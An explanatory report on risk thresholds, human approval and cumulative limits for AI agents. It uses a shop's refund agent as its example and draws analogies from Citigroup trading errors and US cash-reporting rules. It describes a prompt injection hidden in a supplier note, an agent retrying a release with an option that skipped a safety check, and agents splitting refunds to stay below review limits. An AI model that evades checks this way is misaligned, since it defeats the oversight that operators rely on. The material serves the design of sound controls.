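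A team can check the threshold by examining the refunds that score just above it. If the threshold is right, about 6.7% of them should be wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the engine is escalating refunds that aren't worth a $4 review, even if the error rate among all escalated refunds is 20%.

Another method is to plant test cases with known correct answers. Fernandez's software lets an operator submit altered versions of a request and see how the engine would decide each one. Some planted cases should be close to the limit. A fake refund of $10,000 tests whether the rule works at all, while fake refunds of $99.99 and $100 test whether the limit is where the shop intended.

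If the shop sends test cases straight to the engine, it tests only the engine. To test the whole process, it has to send a fake customer message to the agent and make sure that the payment service won't pay out if the check fails.

Neither method finds wrong refunds that the engine allows in normal operation. To find those, the shop has to review a random sample of allowed refunds afterwards. Reviewing 300 would cost $1,200 at $4 each. If the reviewers found no errors and missed none, the shop could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of allowed refunds were wrong. It would learn more about the threshold by sampling extra cases just below it. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it.

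Comparing a threshold only with other thresholds doesn't show that it's right. Fernandez's engine gives each request a risk score, approves requests that score 39 or below, denies those that score 70 or above, and escalates the rest. He moved these limits by up to 10 points in either direction and tested five settings on 20 constructed requests. No setting denied a request that the default approved, and he took this as support for the default. But he used the default's own decisions to define a false denial, so the default could not produce one. Testing whether the default is right would require independent judgements about which requests the engine should approve.

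### A check that never fires

If an engine escalates nothing for a month, the agent may be behaving well, or the engine may have stopped receiving the information it needs. Fernandez describes a filter that removes details from security alerts to reduce noise before AI agents handle them. The removed details include the fields the engine uses to recognise risk. Every score therefore stays low, the engine approves everything without an error, and the system looks safe to a manager reading the log.

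To detect this, Fernandez proposes the boundary activation rate, the share of recent decisions that were "escalate" or "deny". In his test, 20 constructed requests gave a rate of 0.70. After he reduced them all to harmless requests for public data, the rate fell to 0.00. He then created three risky versions of each original request and sent these 60 cases to the same engine. It denied all of them, a rate of 1.00, so the engine was working and the fault had to be in the requests it received.

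He also simulated a gradual failure, in which the filter affected a growing share of requests over five batches. An alarm for a falling rate went off in the second batch, when the rate over the last 40 decisions was still 0.57, while an alarm for a rate below 0.10 went off only in the fifth. The falling-rate alarm might go off later in a real failure, because the simulated filter removed the riskiest requests first, which made the rate fall faster.

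Fernandez is the paper's only author, and his company, TraslaIA, promotes the protocol. The tests used synthetic requests, and their starting rate of 0.70 is far higher than a refund desk would want. If the shop normally escalates or denies 3% of refunds, an alarm set at 0.10 would sound almost constantly. A run of 40 refunds would contain no escalations or denials about 30% of the time by chance, compared with about 0.2% of the time for a run of 200. The shop would therefore need to measure its own normal rate and use a much longer window.

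A normal rate doesn't prove that the check is catching the right actions. Fernandez shows that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can write requests that all score zero. In his test, these requests gradually replaced the risky ones, so the rate fell and the alarm went off. But a few such refund requests mixed into the shop's ordinary traffic would barely change the rate, and the shop would have to find them by sampling the refunds it had allowed.

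## What happens when a case goes to a person

A threshold only selects which actions a person will review. Whether the review prevents harm depends on what happens between the engine's "escalate" result and the payment. Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is a step that a policy can call for, not a control in itself. Someone still has to decide when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what an approval permits.

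### From hold to release

At the shop, a $140 refund would go through six steps.

1. The enforcement point stores the proposed refund with its exact arguments (the order, amount and card). It tells the agent that the refund is waiting, so that the agent can inform the customer and doesn't propose the same refund again.
2. The software sends the case to someone with the authority to decide it. A $140 refund might go to anyone on the service team, and a $5,000 refund to the finance manager.
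3. The reviewer sees the refund, the rule that caused the escalation and the relevant history.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses and gives a reason. A reviewer who thinks $90 would be fair refuses the $140, and the agent has to propose the smaller refund as a new action.
5. If nobody decides within a set time, the software closes the case or passes it to someone else.
6. After an approval, the enforcement point confirms that the waiting call is still the one the reviewer saw, releases it and logs the result.

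The order in which reviewers handle cases can matter as much as their decisions. In May 2018, Citigroup's London trading firm placed matching orders to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its size limit. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's monitoring software did not link the two orders or rank alerts by value, and staff handled alerts in sequence. They resubmitted part of the buy order in time for the closing auction but noticed the rejected sell order only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm US$2.7 million. A review queue should therefore group related cases and put large or urgent ones first.

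### Approving one exact action

Suppose the software records only that a reviewer approved a refund in this conversation. If the agent then misread a digit and sent a call for $410, or the customer persuaded it to change the card, the enforcement point would find an approval on file and pay. To prevent this, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, bind each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw and check again if those arguments change. Their approval screen takes the arguments from a trusted record of the call, because the agent's own description might be wrong.

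The simplest way to do this is for the enforcement point to run the call it has stored. If the agent has to send the call again instead, the software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the tool or any of its arguments changes. It releases the call only if the fingerprint matches the approved one. Each approval should also work only once, or the agent could repeat the $140 refund.

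Binding the arguments isn't enough when they leave out something important. An approval tied only to the name "report.csv" covers whatever the file contains when the email is sent, so the fingerprint has to include the file's contents too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar example from programming. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in that script.

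Facts can also change while a case waits. A colleague may refund the same order by telephone, or the shop may open a fraud investigation into the account. The engine should therefore evaluate its rules again just before releasing the refund. The reviewer's approval satisfies the rule that required a review, but it shouldn't override the rule against refunds to accounts under investigation.

### When nobody answers

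An operator has to decide in advance what happens when a case reaches its time limit, just as it does for when a policy engine breaks down. For payments, refusal is usually better, because the shop can still pay later and nobody can get a bad refund through by flooding the queue.

Waiting can do harm, though. An agent might propose freezing an account that a thief is using, and if the request expires before anyone approves it, the thief stays in control. An operator could let such an action run without approval if staff can easily reverse it. Anthropic's Claude Code ends the process when an unattended agent has had too many actions blocked, because there is nobody to ask.

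The log should record an expired case separately from a refused one. Otherwise, the shop would count unexamined refunds as wrong ones when it recalibrates its scores. A manager can also see from a rise in expired cases that the reviewers can't keep up.

### The hours of review

Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and the engine escalates 3% of them. If a reviewer needs 33 seconds for each case, the 300 cases take 2.75 hours. If the engine escalates 15%, the 1,500 cases take 13.75 hours, more than one person can review in a day. A single reviewer with only 2.75 hours available would have under seven seconds for each case.

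The 33 seconds is about the median time with the best-performing screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. The mean is probably higher, because a few difficult cases can take minutes. If the mean were 60 seconds, the daily totals would be 5 and 25 hours. Neither figure includes time spent calling a customer or writing down a reason.

Cases also arrive unevenly. If half of the day's cases came within two hours, a 3% rate would produce about 1.4 hours of work in that time, and one reviewer could keep up. A 15% rate would produce 6.9 hours of work, and clearing it as it arrived would take four reviewers. A single reviewer would finish almost five hours after the rush ended, and with a one-hour time limit, most of those cases would expire.

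### A test of four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer reading an ordinary approval prompt has no reason to refuse.

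The proposed remedy is a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In this case, the effect is that an attachment containing material from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records that support this description. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

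The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice cases, each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | a short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
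| Exact action | also the exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | also the user's instructions and all earlier steps in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | the same facts as the full log, linked to a statement of their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the further gain from organising those facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which means that under their model the true difference has a 95% probability of being in that range. They hadn't preregistered the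 analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

The ledger did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better. Reviewers did better with the ledger in 12-step workflows, approving 13 of 60 unsafe requests compared with 20 of 60 with the full log, but these groups are small and overlap.

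Volunteers with the ledger answered more comprehension questions correctly than those with the full log (81.7% compared with 76.7%), though this difference is uncertain too. Volunteers found both screens much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a real reviewer would meet. Suppose 20 of the shop's 300 daily escalations are for wrong refunds. At the study's rates, reviewers with the conventional prompt would approve 11 of the wrong refunds and refuse about 23 valid ones. With the ledger, they would approve about 5 wrong refunds but refuse about 40 valid ones. At the earlier assumed costs of $80 for a wrong refund and $30 for refusing a valid one, the two screens would cost the shop almost the same. Reviewers who rarely met a bad request would probably refuse less often, so this calculation shows only that refused valid refunds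 should be counted along with caught errors.

### The monitor behind the ledger

The volunteers saw correct statements. In real use, software has to produce those statements, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately. It records the calls an agent actually makes. When the agent writes a file, the monitor lists every source that went into it as an ancestor, even if the agent copied only part of the material. It then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

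On 120 violating actions, the monitor raised 107 correct alerts, missed 7 violations and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised 5 false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. The violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 separate attacks would. The monitor detected 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the action itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of which files were derived from which, it detected only 48 of those 80.

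The researchers also let the monitor block actions without a reviewer, using two small language models as agents. In 120 runs with attacks, one model carried out an unsafe action in 6 runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the researchers removed part of the monitor's data, it found only 51 of the 80 history-dependent violations. It also blocked every "unknown" case, which lowered the completion rate for legitimate work to 76.7%.

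These results suggest that software could block the violations it recognises and send the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. Hossain and colleagues propose this but didn't test it. They also call for a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, since a reviewer who trusts the ledger may check less. Summaries can also leave out facts, and the ledger's links to the original records only partly address this.

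### What repetition does to reviewers

Twelve decisions are too few to show what happens when approval becomes routine. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through many prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts with its automatic judge.

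The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a permission prompt, because a plan describes a whole piece of work and a prompt shows only one command. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Evidence from real code review points in a similar direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the first half of the year, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient generally.

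Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but can't establish it. The agents received updates during 2025, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments, but the study didn't measure code quality directly. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean changes were waiting in longer queues.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that asking people for approval less often can backfire. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, spending about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per action, and approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of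 action. This cut the prompts to 10.9 on average, but the group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The approval rates aren't a fair comparison on their own, because people who chose "never" didn't see the prompts they would have refused. But even when Yan counted the actions that the rules blocked automatically, the group with rules stopped 20.1 percentage points fewer excessive actions (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. The study had 113 participants across its three versions, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules.

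Tired users can also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do. These counts come from reported problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and deadlines, not growing trust. A product that widens an agent's permissions after a long run of approvals may therefore be doing so because the user has stopped paying attention.

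Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine long runs of approvals. The shop could also seed the review queue with refunds it knows are wrong and measure how many the reviewers catch. This would give it a catch rate for its own staff instead of one measured on volunteers or programmers.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Some limits leave the final decision to the person who sees the warning, and others don't. An error at Citigroup's London firm on 2 May 2022 tested both kinds. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, creating a basket worth US$444 billion.

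The trader checked the size in one field on the screen. Because a price feed was unavailable, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list. A final pop-up showed the total value of the remaining orders, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

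The PRA explains that a trader could override a soft block but not a hard one. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which stopped orders worth US$248 billion, and the other 646 were soft warnings, which stopped nothing. Later controls suspended many of the remaining orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled about 14 minutes after placing the order, but by then the firm had sold US$1.4 billion of shares, and it lost US$48 million.

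There was a warning about the basket's total value, but it was soft, and without price data it couldn't display the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013. According to the FCA, a similar limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. The firm added a US$4 billion limit there 11 days after the incident. It also lowered its hard limit on each stock's order from US$2 billion to US$250 million.

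Other staff were supposed to notice such errors as they happened. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. A third team emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, received no reply and followed up four hours later. An escalation emailed to a team, with no named person and no time limit, can easily go unanswered. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

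The trader was confirming their own order, so the incident doesn't show how an independent reviewer would have performed. A colleague wouldn't have expected −58,000,000 and might have asked about it. The incident does show that hundreds of warnings provide little protection when one click dismisses them. The shop could let reviewers approve refunds up to $5,000 and make the engine deny anything larger, even if a reviewer approves it. A genuine $6,000 refund would then have to wait until someone with authority over the rules made an exception.

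### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and credit decisions. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be one of them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision.

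The article, as reproduced in the *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For biometric identification, the text reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

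Knowing about automation bias won't help a reviewer who has seven seconds for each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system decides how many reviewers to employ and how many cases each one receives.

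These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Sources written before the change, including Kaptein and colleagues' March 2026 paper, give the old date of August 2026.

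### Refusing the agent instead of asking a person

An engine can also return a refusal to the agent and let it try something else, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic points out that mistaken blocks then cause little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way after a single retry. At auto mode's measured rate of 0.4% for mistaken blocks, 10,000 harmless actions would lead to about 40 retries and almost no work for reviewers. If those 40 cases went to a person instead, reviewing them would take about 22 minutes at 33 seconds each, and the agent would have to wait each time.

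The drawback is that the organisation relies on the judge, which missed 17% of the real excessive actions in Anthropic's small test. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Most people may not be that careful. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

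Refusal works best when a safer alternative exists. An agent that can't publish a report on a public website can save it to an internal drive. But a customer with a valid claim for $140 needs exactly that refund, and retrying won't give the agent the authority to pay it. The shop has to send the case to a person or wrongly turn the customer away.

An agent may also look for a way round a refusal. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. Checking each new attempt helps only if the rules cover the alternative. If an agent learns that a $140 refund needs approval, it could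 propose two refunds of $70, and the shop's $100 rule would allow both.

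## How decisions below the limit add up

The two $70 refunds get through because the shop's $100 rule limits each refund but not their total. If an agent makes n decisions, each below a limit L, the total can be anything up to nL, and it can keep growing for as long as the agent works.

### $38,000 without an escalation

Suppose the engine escalates refunds of $100 or more to a reviewer, and the agent pays 400 refunds of $95. The engine escalates none of them, so the shop pays out $38,000 without anyone reviewing the refunds.

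If all 400 claims were valid, the shop owed the money. But if the agent misread the returns policy and paid people who weren't entitled to refunds, the $100 rule let it repeat the mistake 400 times.

Small probabilities add up too. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.5% chance of violating a policy, an engine that escalates at 1% will escalate none of them, but the expected number of violations is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

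The expected number of violations is five whether or not the decisions are independent, but the 99.3% chance of at least one violation assumes independence. If all 1,000 decisions rest on the same reading of one clause, they may all be right or all be wrong. The chance of any violation is then only 0.5%, but a wrong reading would produce 1,000 violations at once.

An organisation might reasonably accept five violations. Under the cost rule for escalation, a 1% threshold is correct if a review costs $4, reviewers catch three quarters of violations, and each violation costs about $533. Allowing all 1,000 decisions then costs about $2,667 on average. Reviewing them all costs $4,000 and still leaves about $667 in losses. The threshold is a mistake only if the organisation also has to limit the total, for example with a daily spending limit or a cap on violations.

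The way an operator measures harm can also hide the total. *G-CARB* (2026), a paper on when to stop an agent partway through a task, examines a measure that divides harm by the number of actions taken. If an agent does something harmful at the last step of a 100-step task, the task's harm rate is 1%. An agent that did this in 60% of its tasks would never exceed a 1% limit. *G-CARB* therefore counts whether harm occurred at any point in the task.

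### Three orders of $90

A second rule doesn't help if the engine lacks the facts to apply it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. It needs approval for any order above $100 and may not spend more than $250 a day. The agent places three $90 orders in one day. Each complies with the order limit, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit. A check that examines one order at a time can't detect this.

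Using a better language model or a more careful reviewer for that check wouldn't solve the problem, because the request doesn't include the amount already spent. The day's first and third orders can have the same supplier, items and price, yet only the third breaks the daily limit, because $180 has already been spent. A stateless check receives the same information both times, so it has to give the same answer. If it allows both orders, it misses the violation, and if it denies both, it blocks a legitimate purchase.

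Fernandez demonstrated this with 500 synthetic requests for financial transfers, each with a risk score of 35, which was low enough for approval. An engine that scored each request separately approved all 500. His engine used the same scoring but also kept a record of earlier requests. It approved two requests before it began escalating, and it was denying requests after 11 actions. Fernandez designed every request to pass on its own, so the test confirms the logic but doesn't show how often real agents behave this way.

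The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues gives a less artificial comparison. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when they removed its cumulative record. It also needed the user's original restriction to compare that record with. Without the restriction, it detected 30 of the 80 violations and raised false alerts on 15 of 120 legitimate actions.

Pandey and colleagues checked the published designs of several guardrails against eight classes of violation in which permitted actions combine into a forbidden result. Approving each tool call separately could catch none of them, while four more elaborate designs could each catch between three and seven. The researchers didn't run the software, so these figures are the most the designs could achieve.

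### What it costs to bound the total with a lower limit

A limit on each decision also limits the total if the number of decisions is limited. If the shop pays at most 400 refunds a day, each below $100, it can't lose more than $40,000 a day. It can reduce that figure by lowering the limit on each refund or by capping the number that go out without review, but either change gives reviewers more work.

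Suppose the 400 refunds on a typical day consist of 100 each at $10, $30, $60 and $95, and the shop wants no more than $5,000 to go out unreviewed. The table uses the earlier figures of 33 seconds and $4 for each review.

| Refunds that need no review | Most that could go out unreviewed among 400 refunds | Reviews on the typical day | Reviewers' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | $40,000 | 0 | none | $0 |
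| Below $50 | $20,000 | 200 | 1.8 hours | $800 |
| Below $12.50 | $5,000 | 300 | 2.8 hours | $1,200 |
| Below $100, for the first 50 refunds only | $5,000 | 350 | 3.2 hours | $1,400 |

With the $50 limit, $4,000 goes out unreviewed on a typical day, which is under the $5,000 maximum. But on a day with 400 refunds of $49, the shop would pay $19,600 without a review. Only the $12.50 limit and the cap of 50 guarantee the maximum. The $12.50 limit sends three quarters of refunds to a person, including the $30 ones. A $4 review of a $30 refund is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds about 18%.

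The $12.50 limit also stops guaranteeing the maximum if the number of refunds grows. With 800 refunds a day, up to $10,000 could go out unreviewed. The cap of 50 works at any volume, but the engine has to count the refunds it has already allowed, which makes this a simple stateful check. The cap is also wasteful, because a $10 refund uses up as much of the allowance as a $95 one. A running total in dollars would avoid this.

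Limiting the chance of any violation takes even more review time. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of any violation in 1,000 decisions without assuming independence, the operator would have to keep the chance for each decision at or below 0.005%. Every decision in the earlier example exceeds this, so all 1,000 would go to reviewers and take 9.2 hours. If the reviewers caught three quarters of the violations, 1.25 would still get through on average. Assuming independence, the chance that at least one would get through is 71%.

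The operator would also struggle to show that a decision's risk was as low as 0.005%. To be fairly confident that a group of decisions has a violation rate below that, the operator would need about 60,000 past decisions without a violation.

### Why small decisions accumulate

Ordinary volume can produce a large total. A busy agent may pay hundreds of small refunds because hundreds of customers have small claims. Kurady and colleagues focus on cases like this, in which every part of a workflow does its job and nobody is trying to avoid a rule. Their evidence is arithmetic and constructed examples, with no measurements, and three of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai. The paper therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

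Feedback could also teach an agent to propose smaller steps. Suppose a developer trains an agent to resolve complaints quickly. A $140 refund waits for a reviewer, while two $70 refunds go out immediately, so splitting the payment resolves the complaint faster. With enough training, the agent could come to prefer two payments even if no one instructed it to avoid review. Within a single conversation, a refusal could also lead an agent to propose smaller payments.

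Fernandez fixed his 500 requests in advance, so his test can't show whether agents learn to split requests. Anthropic's incident of the skipped safety check can't show this either, because it involved no splitting. An operator could test for learned splitting by giving an agent the same $140 claims with the threshold on and with it off. If the agent pays more refunds per claim when the threshold is on, the threshold is changing its behaviour.

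When each agent has its own limit, dividing work among more agents raises the total that can be approved without review. Ten purchasing agents with a $250 daily limit each can spend $2,500 a day between them. Fernandez tested a case in which several agents sent similar requests about one shared resource. His engine kept a separate record for each agent and approved exactly two requests from each, so 100 agents would get 200 approvals. He presents this as a success because the total grows no faster than the number of agents. However, the total still grows with each added agent, even if the organisation's budget is fixed.

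Splitting activity across accounts has a similar effect. If the shop allows three unreviewed refunds per customer, someone with four accounts can receive twelve. Kurady and colleagues point out that keeping more records doesn't correct a total if the system has assigned the transactions to the wrong people. The shop could group accounts by delivery address or payment card, but it would sometimes combine unrelated refunds from housemates.

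People also split transactions deliberately. Kurady and colleagues cite work by Ahad and colleagues in which each part of a divided task passed several safety classifiers even though the combined plan violated security constraints. This shows that splitting can defeat checks on AI systems, but the splitting was part of the experiment, so the result doesn't measure how often attackers try it.

Even an accurate total may not reveal a patient thief. Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, analyse thefts so small that normal variation hides them, such as taking one coin from each fare box on a public transport system. They describe the account's balance at time t as

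Xₜ = −θΛₜ + Wₜ,

where Λₜ is the amount stolen so far, θ is 1 if there is a thief and 0 if there isn't, and Wₜ is random variation. The owner can observe only the balance. As it changes, the owner revises the probability that a thief exists, and can pay a fixed cost to shut out any thief. The thief chooses how fast to steal, knowing that faster theft is easier to notice.

Suppose the shop's daily refunds vary independently around a known average, with a standard deviation of $500, and someone steals $50 a day. After n days the thief has taken $50n, while the standard deviation of total refunds is $500√n. The theft equals one standard deviation after 100 days, when it amounts to $5,000, and two standard deviations after 400 days, when it amounts to $20,000.

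In Ekström and colleagues' solution, the owner acts once the probability of theft reaches a set level, provided that shutting the thief out is cheap enough. If it costs more, the owner partly randomises the decision to stop. They describe the model as stylised, since it has only one possible thief, who is either active throughout or absent, and an account that never runs out of money.

### The $10,000 cash report

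US banks have dealt with splitting for decades. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, traces the banks' duty to report cash transactions above $10,000 to a 1972 Treasury regulation. Each report a bank files gives investigators information but doesn't stop the transaction, so it works like an escalation that releases the payment without waiting for a reviewer.

If a bank looked at each transaction separately, a customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000. Congress and the Treasury responded with two measures.

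In October 1986, Congress made structuring a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars people from structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions to evade the reporting requirement. Attempting it or helping someone else do it is also an offence. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

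According to GAO, the Treasury required banks in 1987 to add related transactions together. The current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and if they total more than $10,000 in cash paid in, or in cash paid out, during one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so a customer can't gain an extra day by depositing cash on a Saturday.

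The two measures cover different cases:

| How a customer pays in $18,000 | Does the one-day rule require a report? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows both deposits are for the same person | Yes, if the purpose is to avoid the report |
| $9,000 at one bank on Monday and again on Tuesday | No | Yes, if the purpose is to avoid the report |
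| $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | Yes, if the purpose is to avoid the report |
| $9,000 of ordinary shop takings on each of two days | No | No |

The one-day rule fixed the problem of same-day splitting within a single bank, whatever the customer's reason. It doesn't cover customers who wait a day, use another bank, or send someone whom the bank doesn't connect with them. The criminal offence covers those cases too, but only if the customer is trying to avoid the report. The offence can deter people, but it doesn't add up the transactions, so investigators still have to find the pattern and prove that the customer meant to avoid the report.

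Congress added a way to find such patterns in 1992, when it authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, including transactions that seem designed to stay below the limit. According to the Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, which is critical of the reporting system, a transaction below $10,000 is among the most common reasons for filing a report. Banks therefore often suspect splitting, but the reports don't show how often they are right, since ordinary businesses also deposit amounts just below $10,000.

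### What adding up transactions requires

It has proved difficult to apply the condition that a bank must know whose money it is. GAO found that some banks record who is making every cash transaction, and some start at a low amount such as $500. Three large banks don't collect this information below $10,000. The bank that starts at $500 told GAO that it often collects information it never needs. A bank that starts at $10,000 may have no record connecting two $9,000 deposits by the same stranger.

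It is also difficult to decide when a bank should add together the transactions of companies with a common owner, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, had to issue guidance on this. An earlier ruling concerned a person whose three companies had separate tax numbers and accounts. The owner regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses, so the separate accounts didn't reflect how the businesses ran.

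Combining too many transactions in one report makes it less useful. One large bank told GAO about combined reports with more than 750 parties. Some investigators said large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. A shop that grouped refunds too broadly would create a similar problem for its reviewers.

FinCEN has also tried lower limits. In March 2025, it ordered money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 (Fernandez, Caballero and colleagues of the law firm Holland & Knight, 2025). The latest version of the order, in force from 3 September 2026, starts at $1,000 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, FinCEN also encourages businesses to report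 transactions that customers appear to have split to stay below $1,000. FinCEN is therefore still looking for split transactions under the lower limit, but in smaller amounts.

The number of reports shows how much work a low limit creates. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the year. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 limit has never been adjusted for inflation. If it had been, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023. GAO estimates that adjusting the limit would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year.

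The IRS, the US tax agency, defends the present limit as a key indicator of financial crime. FinCEN's figures give this some support, since the main subject appeared in a cash report in 66.8% of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025. But only 11.7% of investigations began with any kind of report to FinCEN, and 9.2% of those, or about 1% of all investigations, began with a cash report. Cash reports therefore seem more useful for building a case than for starting one. The Treasury is now considering higher limits, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* describes.

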